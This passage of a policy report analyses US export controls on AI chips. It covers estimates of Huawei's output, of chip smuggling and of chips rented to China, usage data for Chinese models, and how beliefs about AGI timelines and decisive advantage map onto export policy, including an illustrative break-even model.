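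| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

The total matches a press report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but this is weak confirmation because the largest number in the table also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. A forecast by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, supports the idea that memory is the main constraint. It forecast that by the end of 2025 SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturing partner, would have enough capacity to no longer be the bottleneck.

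Huawei's chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI therefore counts Huawei's 1.5 million chips as equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, and the 5.9 million chips it expects Nvidia to produce as equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's total is a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. These figures are based on chip specifications, and Huawei probably does worse in practice because its software is less mature.

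The performance gap between individual American and Huawei chips seems likely to grow. The Council on Foreign Relations compared the two companies' plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2027 was nearly the same, but both relied on the companies' announcements, so their agreement adds little evidence.

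Epoch AI uses Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, as a proxy for the whole industry. This is reasonable for judging the trend, but it understates China's total production because the estimates leave out other Chinese companies' chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China made, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Partly because of American controls on memory and chipmaking machines, Huawei would have few chips to sell, so restrictions on chips are less likely to send it many customers.

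### Chinese chips in other countries

Kessler's testimony implied that few Ascend chips would be available for export in 2025, and nobody appears to have published evidence that a Tier 2 country has bought them in large numbers since. Huawei has bid to build data centers for the Egyptian government, but the bid does not show that Egypt has bought any chips.

Huawei could not have supplied the largest Tier 2 buyers. The reported plan to let the Emirates import 500,000 Nvidia chips a year would give them the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, nearly twice what Huawei will produce in 2026. Even filling the Diffusion Rule's three-year quota for a single country, 50,000 H100s, would take almost 6 percent of Huawei's output for the year. Chinese companies also want Huawei's chips, and Kessler said Huawei could not meet the demand it already had.

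Small sales made for political reasons are more plausible. A government that wants 2,000 chips for public services would need about a thousandth of Huawei's 2026 production, and Beijing might well consider that customer worth supplying. Huawei's lower price could also help. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT will cost about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth often determines how fast a chatbot can write its answers, so a buyer who only wants to run models might find Huawei's chip good enough.

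The lack of foreign sales so far is weaker evidence against substitution than it looks, because companies in most countries could buy American chips without a license from May 2025 to November 2026 and had little reason to try Huawei's. The Gulf states are a better test because they did need licenses. They spent months negotiating with Washington and, as far as is known, did not switch.

Chinese developers have had more reason than anyone to leave Nvidia, because Washington has refused China chips more often than any other country, but they have mostly kept using American chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the think tank CNAS, cites Epoch AI data on 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips. The count covers only models whose hardware is public,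 and some of the American chips were bought legally.

Buyers who were denied US chips therefore could not have switched to Huawei in large numbers in 2025 or 2026, despite fears that they would, because Huawei had too few chips. It is unclear whether they would switch around 2030 if Washington rationed chips again and Huawei had found enough memory. A government planning data centers for the next decade might care more about that than about this year's supply.

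### Which models people use

The idea that foreign buyers will come to depend on American technology applies to models as well as chips. The best public data on models come from OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of about 100 trillion tokens that went through the service, focusing on the 13 months to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They could see which model handled each request but not the text.

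The study is the basis for the often repeated claim that Chinese models went from about 1 percent of usage to about 15 percent in a year, but its figures are more complicated. Chinese open models had as little as 1.2 percent of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, mostly in the second half of the year. Over the year they averaged 13.0 percent. Open models from elsewhere averaged 13.7 percent, and closed models from outside China averaged about 70 percent. The remaining share, roughly 3 percent, presumably went to closed Chinese models.

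DeepSeek was the most popular open developer, with 14.4 trillion tokens, compared with 5.6 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen models and 4.0 trillion for Meta's Llama models. So by late 2025, users of open models often preferred Chinese ones.

OpenRouter's data are less "representative" of how people use these models than Aubakirova and colleagues say. They leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI and people who use ChatGPT in its own app. OpenRouter's customers are mostly those who want to compare many models and switch between them easily, so they are more likely to try a cheap Chinese one. The data also leave out companies that download an open model and run it themselves, which would lower the measured Chinese share. Download counts could fill part of that gap, but only roughly, since one downloaded copy may serve a million users or none.

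According to Epoch AI's research collection *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI companies earned about a tenth as much from AI in 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, because anyone can run the open ones without paying the developer. But the gap suggests that customers with large budgets still mostly buy from American companies.

The OpenRouter data are more useful on how quickly people switch. DeepSeek's models handled over half of all open-model tokens in late 2024, but a year later no single model had more than about 25%. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, went from nothing to substantial traffic within one quarter. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to "low switching friction", though they found that some early users, whose needs a model apparently suited unusually well, stayed with it much longer than later users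 did. On the whole, these findings weaken the hope that a foreign customer who starts with an American model will keep it. However, OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, and a hospital with a model built into its records system would find it harder.

### Chinese models on American chips

OpenRouter's data don't link models to chips, so they can't show directly whether buyers of American chips use American models. But selling them the chips doesn't ensure that they will. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia supplied more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest. So any provider outside China that offers a DeepSeek or Qwen model is almost certainly running it on American-designed chips.

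Chinese developers also train on American chips. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, who found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. Chinese companies cannot legally buy these chips, so the laboratories must have rented or smuggled any they used. DePue inferred the use from the models, and nobody outside the laboratories can check their hardware.

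Chips look harder to replace than models. Chinese companies have gone to considerable trouble and risk to get Nvidia's, even when their own government wanted them to buy domestic ones. This could be because their programmers depend on CUDA, or only because Huawei's chips are slower and in short supply, and the evidence fits both explanations. Supporters of exports need the first explanation to be true, because buyers whose only problem is supply will leave Nvidia when they get a better offer.

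### Estimates of smuggled chips

There is no official count of smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist explain that American sellers risk criminal penalties only for willful violations, which gives them little reason to look closely at their customers. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

Grunewald and Fist therefore estimated smuggling in 2024 from news reports and online advertisements. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including one broker's order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. The researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, though they warn that this information is patchy and probably unreliable. They used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from the known cases and reached a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with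 a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The median would represent about a tenth of the computing power for training that China acquired that year.

In October 2023 the same researchers' median forecast was that smugglers would move 12,500 chips in 2024. Their median rose elevenfold after reporters investigated the trade, which shows how much these estimates depend on what reporters happen to find.

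Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much AI computing power was diverted to China through 2025. The first starts from alleged cases of diversion, which involve about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. It discounts this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. The first method gives a median equivalent to 530,000 H100s and the second 700,000, which Epoch AI combines into a single estimate of 660,000.

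| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | Cumulative, with a projection for 2025 | 452,000 H100s | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100s |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100s | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s |

These estimates agree more closely than their methods justify. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers largely from the CNAS model. If CNAS misjudged the number of Chinese sellers, all three estimates are wrong.

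Epoch AI's figure also depends heavily on how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate of about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Each chip in a detected case counts as four smuggled chips at a rate of 25 percent, ten at 10 percent, and little more than one at 80 percent. Epoch AI admits that it can't tell from the evidence which rate is right.

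Two cases account for about 90 percent of the alleged total, one involving servers from the American company Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Epoch AI says it is "almost certain" that smugglers moved more than 300,000 H100s' worth of chips, because most smuggling goes undetected. That seems too confident, since so much of the total comes from two unproven cases and Epoch AI's own range starts at 290,000.

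Even so, this evidence suggests that smuggling is not trivial. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power would be about a third of China's total at the end of 2025. At the upper end of the range, most of the total would be smuggled.

### Prosecutions and trade records

American prosecutors have charged several Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth arrived in China in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the total did. The courts have not yet tested these allegations.

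The figure for Megaspeed comes from press reports, not from charges. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's inspectors found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or in a data center the inspectors didn't visit. Singapore's authorities complained in November 2026 that they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in the investigation, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Malaysia's trade ministry says it hasn't cleared the company.

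The cases with the firmest evidence are much smaller. A plea deal in the Hao Global case supports a figure of 1,776 H100s reaching China. Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. That case is larger, but it rests on suspicion.

Trade records can be used to look for smuggling without relying on informants. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smugglers declaring servers as other goods when they left Malaysia. Some Chinese sellers told reporters that they labeled shipments as tea or toys. But some of the gap could have legitimate causes, because customs agencies classify goods differently and a server made in Malaysia may reach China through another country.

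C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most of them with ties to the government and the defense industry, had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months.

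These sums are far smaller than the estimates, and amount to less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian trade data. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so it would have missed shipments by smugglers competent enough to leave the names out. Its study proves that restricted chips reach the kind of buyer the controls are meant to stop, but it can't show how many do.

### Renting in Southeast Asia

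Estimates of smuggling leave out chips rented abroad, which stay outside China. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia's government said it was checking the report.

Some Chinese companies apparently bought advanced chips outright through foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026 BIS reminded sellers that these subsidiaries need a license. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) relays a report that subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had been buying the chips, probably in the hundreds of thousands, though that number comes from one unnamed source. If it is even roughly right, the confusion after the Diffusion Rule's withdrawal let through more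 chips than most smuggling cases did.

People in Malaysia's data-center industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times. That half, 700 megawatts, could power more than 400,000 H100s if it ran nothing else. Some of it surely runs ordinary servers, though newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity. Malaysia has not required data centers to disclose their users. Nvidia requires its cloud partners there to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, so a share near half is plausible.

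ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, estimates Chinese companies' total computing power in two ways. One analyst counted the chips that the companies had bought, made, smuggled or could reach remotely. Another calculated how many they would need to train and serve their models. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100s, but they claimed to be confident only within an order of magnitude and named remote access as one of the two biggest unknowns.

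In April ChinaTalk estimated that chips rented abroad made up more than a third of China's supply. By November, using a new model, it had lowered the estimate to about a fifth. The drop probably reflects the new method more than any change in Southeast Asia. Rented chips matter more for training the most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the computing power China can use for that training, and expects the new rental control to add about six months to the American lead if Commerce enforces it.

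Chinese companies clearly rent American chips in Southeast Asia on a large scale. The share of their computing power that comes from these rentals is much less certain, and the six-month forecast depends on it.

### Where the computing power is

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. The remaining 18 percent or so has gone to all other countries, including France, Japan, India and the Gulf states. Epoch AI based these figures on customs records and estimates of domestic production.

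In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters was in the United States, similar to the newer figure, and 15 percent was in China. China's lower share in the newer data doesn't show that it fell behind, because the earlier dataset lists known clusters and the newer one tracks shipments. Customs records would also tend to count a smuggled chip in the first country it reached. If they miss all of the 660,000 smuggled chips that Epoch AI estimates, about 3 percent of the world total, China's share would be nearer 13 percent.

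Ownership of AI computing power is even more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its data cover chips from five makers and miss some owners, so the exact share is uncertain.

These figures support the Diffusion Rule's assumption that the United States could largely decide who got advanced chips. They also show that the Tier 2 countries the two administrations argued over had little of the world's AI hardware, though even a small share can matter a great deal to a Chinese laboratory that has no better source.

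But a chip's location and ownership don't reveal who is using it, because many owners rent out their systems over a network, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. If an American company owns a data center in Johor and rents it to a Chinese laboratory, the chips count as Malaysian in one of Epoch AI's datasets and American in the other, and neither dataset can identify the Chinese user.

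## Which beliefs about AGI would justify each policy

The United States is ahead of China in AI by several measures, and American officials disagree about which lead matters most. Most of their arguments concern one of three gaps:

- The frontier gap is how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Sacks put it at six to nine months in June 2026.
- The computing gap is the difference in the AI chips the two countries can use. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022.
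- The adoption gap is the difference in how much the rest of the world uses each country's chips, models and services. Nobody measures it well, but China's leading AI companies earned about a tenth as much from AI in 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

These gaps affect one another. Developers with more chips can train better models, and better models attract customers whose payments fund more chips. But a single sale can widen one gap and narrow another. When Nvidia sells chips to a Malaysian data center, more of the world runs on American hardware. If the data center rents those chips to a Chinese lab, the computing gap narrows, and perhaps the frontier gap too.

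### The gap that matters most in each policy

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS tried to protect the frontier gap, mostly by limiting computing power. Mondaq's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired But AI Remains In Geopolitical Crosshairs* (2025) compares the 2027 ceiling for approved Tier 2 companies, which it puts at 0.2 gigawatts, with the 68 gigawatts that Goldman Sachs expected AI data centers to add worldwide. The comparison makes the rule look much tighter than it was, because the ceiling applied to each company in each country. The rule also restricted India and Brazil, so it wasn't only about China.

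The American AI Exports Program focuses on adoption. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's March 2026 announcement, William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said continued American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies". Taken literally, this means a country with the best models and the most chips could still lose its lead by not exporting them.

Selling H200s to China is an adoption policy with some protection for the computing gap. In the Federal Register, BIS limited the new review policy to chips already on sale in the United States. The law firm Pillsbury notes that Chinese buyers also need procedures to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely. The main protection is the cap, which allows China one H200 for every two that go to American customers. That two-to-one advantage is much smaller than seven to one. If Chinese companies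 used the whole allowance, the computing gap might well narrow, although American companies can also buy newer chips.

The Remote Access Rule is almost exclusively about the computing gap. BIS limited the chips Chinese companies can rent but left foreign buyers in most countries free to buy as many as they like.

### Which beliefs favor which gap

A person's views on AGI suggest which gap to worry about. The table shows the most natural connections.

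| Question | Belief | Gap it favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | AGI will arrive within about five years | Frontier and computing | Chips sold today will still be running when it arrives |
| Timing | AGI is decades away | Adoption | Today's chips will be scrap by then, but customers and technical standards may last |
| Decisive advantage | A lead of a few months could become permanent | Frontier | Rivals would have no second chance |
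| Decisive advantage | Rivals will always catch up within a year or so | Adoption | Income and users outlast the lead of any one model |
| Computing power | The side with the most chips will have the best models | Computing | Governments can count and stop chips more easily than ideas |
| Computing power | Better methods can make up for fewer chips | Frontier, or adoption if the methods leak | Secrecy protects methods, and export controls on chips do not |

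The question about decisive advantage probably matters most. Someone can expect AGI by 2028 and still think that several companies will reach it within months of one another, in which case selling chips to friendly countries would do little harm. Sacks's August 2025 post was mainly about the gaps between companies rather than the date of AGI. He said that no company was pulling away from the others.

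### A break-even calculation

The following model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It asks when the United States should let a foreign buyer have a batch of chips. Selling is worth it when

M + bK > dpV

- M is the direct gain from the sale, such as revenue and influence.
- b is the chance that a buyer who is refused switches to a Chinese supplier.
- K is what that switch would cost the United States.
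- d is the share of the chips that smugglers divert, or owners rent, to rivals.
- p is the chance that a lead at the frontier proves decisive.
- V is what a decisive lead would be worth.

The left side is what the United States gains by selling, including the loss it avoids by keeping the customer. The right side is what it can expect to lose by helping its rivals. Rearranging gives the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

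break-even p = (M + bK) / (dV)

Suppose M = 1, K = 4 and V = 100, so that a decisive lead is worth a hundred times the direct gain from the sale. If a quarter of refused buyers would switch (b = 0.25) and a tenth of the chips would serve rivals (d = 0.1), the break-even p is (1 + 1) / 10 = 0.2. Someone should then favor the sale if they think the chance of a decisive lead is below 20 percent, and oppose it if they think the chance is higher.

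| Case | b | d | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Buyers more likely to switch | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Less diversion and renting | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Half the chips serve Chinese customers | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Direct sale to China, where the buyer is certain to switch if refused | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

In the third case, anyone even slightly unsure that the frontier lead will be decisive should sell, because so few chips reach rivals. The fourth case resembles Malaysia, where people in the industry believe that about half of data-center capacity serves the Chinese market. If a control on rentals cut d there from 0.5 to 0.1, the break-even p would rise from 0.04 to 0.2. Controls on diversion and renting can therefore make exports acceptable to people who would otherwise oppose them.

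A person who puts p at 0.1 would sell in the first three cases and refuse in the last two. That is close to American policy toward third countries in November 2026, when Commerce promoted exports to most of the world and BIS restricted exports to Southeast Asia and rentals to Chinese companies. But the same p would justify the H200 sales only if K were above 9, more than twice the assumed figure, which would mean believing that Huawei's growth is extremely harmful to America.

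Much of the public argument can be read as a dispute about b and d. When the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule, a European Commission spokesman said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. In the model's terms, his claim is that d is close to zero in Europe. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the rule had sent 120 nations a message that they couldn't necessarily count on American supply. If he is right, b can rise even in countries whose orders are never refused, since a cautious government may look for a second supplier in advance.

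Huang goes further, saying in 2025 that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, as Capacity's *Nvidia CEO* reports. On this view, each refusal to sell now raises b for all later sales. He may be right that the controls motivated Chinese companies, but Huawei had too few chips to sell in 2025 and 2026 for that to change b much.

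The model assumes that harm grows in proportion to d, but a Chinese laboratory may need a certain number of chips to catch up, in which case the first few thousand would do little harm and the next few thousand a great deal. The result is also very sensitive to V. Someone who thinks AGI will settle the century's balance of power could reasonably set V at 10,000, which lowers the break-even p in the starting case to 0.002 and makes almost no sale worthwhile.

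A more serious omission is the danger BIS stressed in January 2025. A terrorist who steals a model's weights can do terrible damage even if no one has a decisive lead. Including this danger would add a term to the right side, which would count against some sales even when p is zero.

The model also covers only whether to permit a sale. Promoting a sale is a separate decision, because diplomats' time and federal loans have other uses and, as Winter-Levy and Tawil warned, companies would pursue some of these deals without help.

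### When timelines point the other way

The table suggests that people who expect AGI soon should want strict controls, but some of them could reasonably want looser controls in the Gulf. If the next few years are decisive, American companies need as much computing power as possible right away, and finding electricity and sites at home takes time, especially when local residents object. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent of Americans said they would oppose a new data center in their community. The Abu Dhabi campus offers five gigawatts, and under the reported plan American companies would get four fifths of the chips sent to the Emirates.

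This argument depends on the United States controlling chips in another country. The Emirati government could delay permits, demand access or let Chinese engineers get too close to the chips. Someone with the same short AGI timeline who trusts security in Abu Dhabi less, and so worries more about stolen weights, would want those chips in Texas, even if they came online a year later.

Long timelines can also favor controls. Restrictions on chipmaking machines may take a decade or more to have their full effect, because factories can keep using the machines they already have. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 has more reason to care about that effect than someone who expects it in 2027. The military reasons BIS gave for controls in 2022, such as hypersonic weapons and nuclear design, don't depend on AGI.

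But a long timeline also gives China more time to build its own chip industry, which strengthens Huang's case. A person's AGI forecast is little help in predicting whether the controls or China's effort to escape them would win over twenty years, because that depends mostly on factories and engineers.

### Lobbying, trade talks and diplomacy

Officials also chose these policies for reasons that had nothing to do with AI forecasts. Even the Diffusion Rule, the policy most clearly built around frontier models, also had a diplomatic purpose. On the day of the rule's release, Winter-Levy (2025) wrote in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* that it made chip sales a diplomatic tool for extracting geopolitical and technological concessions. He expected the Trump administration to face the same security pressures and economic incentives, whatever it decided about the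 rule.

In the spring of 2025, Trump officials considered replacing the tiers with agreements between governments and lowering the limit for small orders from 1,700 H100s to 500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia asks US government to ease AI GPU export rules*. The reported motive was leverage in trade talks, so the lower limit is not good evidence that the new administration was more worried about dangerous AI than the old one.

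Investment had a similar role in the Gulf. The Emirates had pledged to invest as much as $1.4 trillion over ten years when Washington began working out its new terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia celebrates dumping of Biden-era AI chip export rules*. An administration that wanted the money would have favored the sales regardless of when, or whether, it expected AGI.

Lobbying is harder to trace because much of it happens in private. ABC News reported that Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule in response to complaints from the industry and other countries. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Huang personally lobbied President Trump to loosen the limits on sales to China. Neither report shows what the officials believed. Lobbyists may have persuaded them that substitution was a real danger, or they may have wanted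 to please a powerful company.

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" in the administration. A policy that one faction wrote and another has to enforce may not match anybody's beliefs very well.

### The change from "AI" to "super intelligence"

On September 22, 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes AI sound fake, and that American government documents would now call it "super intelligence". Soon after the speech, a State Department official emailed the new wording to the department's international organizations bureau, according to the Associated Press' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*. A week later, the president signed an executive order applying the new term to the whole executive branch.

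Section 1 of the order, which Hindustan Times printed in full, says today's frontier systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". But Section 3 defines super intelligence using the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people set. That includes an online shop's system for recommending shoes. BIS exempted systems of that kind from the Remote Access Rule because it saw no comparable security threat in them.

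Researchers use "superintelligence" very differently, to mean AI that is better than people at every conceivable mental task, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), which judges that current models are nowhere near that level.

Agencies adopted the term quickly. By October 2 the International Trade Administration had a "National SI Center" for exporters, on a page whose picture was still labeled "National AI Center". A State Department cable later that month extended the wording to emails, speeches and job titles, but not to legal language or historical records, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). On November 13 the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, and BIS released the Remote Access Rule three days later.

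The order makes official language a poor guide to what officials believe, because a mention of superintelligence in an American export document now shows only that its writers followed instructions. Before September 2026, such a mention would have been strong evidence that the writers expected very powerful AI.

### Evidence that officials' beliefs changed

Some officials did talk as if the stakes had risen. Financial Express' *From ‘hoax’ to ‘AI Force’* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", which is about as close as he has come to calling a lead in AI decisive. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said it was changing its national security strategy as well as its terminology, and that the head of the renamed office promised "decisive military superiority across every domain". The president also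 created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

The people who wrote the Remote Access Rule may have been more worried about AI than their colleagues. BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Treasury Secretary Bessent feared that AI models beyond human control could cause chaos in the American financial system, according to Minval Politika's *ИИ становится политической ловушкой для Трампа*, a Russian-language account of an article in The Economist. That account, published in October, still described opponents of regulation such as Sacks and Huang as having the most influence over the president. Huang resigned a month later, and the rule came out within days.

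The law firm WilmerHale calls the rule a "significant policy shift" because BIS had long told cloud companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power. Officials presumably reversed that advice because they thought the problem had become more serious.

### Evidence that words and politics changed

President Trump attributed the new term to how the old one sounded. Hindustan Times describes the order as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI when many Americans blamed it for higher electricity bills and lost jobs. The White House denied that the change was only a matter of image. In a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, it said the name "conveys the true capabilities" of the technology.

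Little changed besides the name. In an October message, the Marine Corps told personnel that the term covered the same technologies as before and that the rules on security, privacy and purchasing had not changed. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue.

President Trump's other statements that September suggest that he had adoption in mind. He called AI the next Industrial Revolution or Internet and said it might reach a quarter of the country's GDP, Financial Express reports. An industrial revolution makes many countries richer over decades, unlike a race that one side wins outright. He also dismissed warnings that AI might destroy humanity as a hoax. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that presenting American primacy as a matter of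 national security lets the administration call any slowdown dangerous. Officials can therefore talk of winning to argue against regulation at home, so such talk may reveal little about what they expect from AI.

The Nvidia scandal explains the timing of the Remote Access Rule better than a change of mind does. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Officials already had reason to worry about companies such as Megaspeed. According to NPR's summary of a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and a criminal investigation followed in 2025. By June 2025 Nvidia had put the company on its own "no sell" list. In the model's terms, the government had evidence that d was high well over a year before it acted.

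The administration's stated goals hardly changed either. Capacity's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports that in May 2025 Kessler promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. BIS announced the November 2026 rule with nearly the same two aims, "global adoption of American technology" and protection against its misuse. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats the rule as a specific response to Chinese companies renting chips from their neighbors, an explanation that requires no new belief about AGI. On the day BIS released the rule, President Trump said that selling chips below the most advanced level was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI chips*.

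The contents of the rule are the best evidence of whether officials had come to believe that superintelligence was close. Officials who believed that would have worried about who could get hold of the best models, but in the same document BIS repealed the only export control on model weights and left the policy on H200 sales to China unchanged.

Words and politics therefore seem to explain most of what happened that autumn, although some officials may still have been worried. Bessent said he had wanted action against Megaspeed for months, so his views may not have changed much either. He and his allies apparently gained influence when Nvidia lost its chief executive.

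The order may produce better evidence of official beliefs. It gave Kratsios, as science adviser, until November 28 to propose a legal definition of super intelligence that reflects the abilities described in Section 1. If he keeps the existing definition of AI, the new term will just be another name for AI. A narrower definition would require the administration to specify which systems it considers superintelligent, and Congress could then write export controls for those systems.
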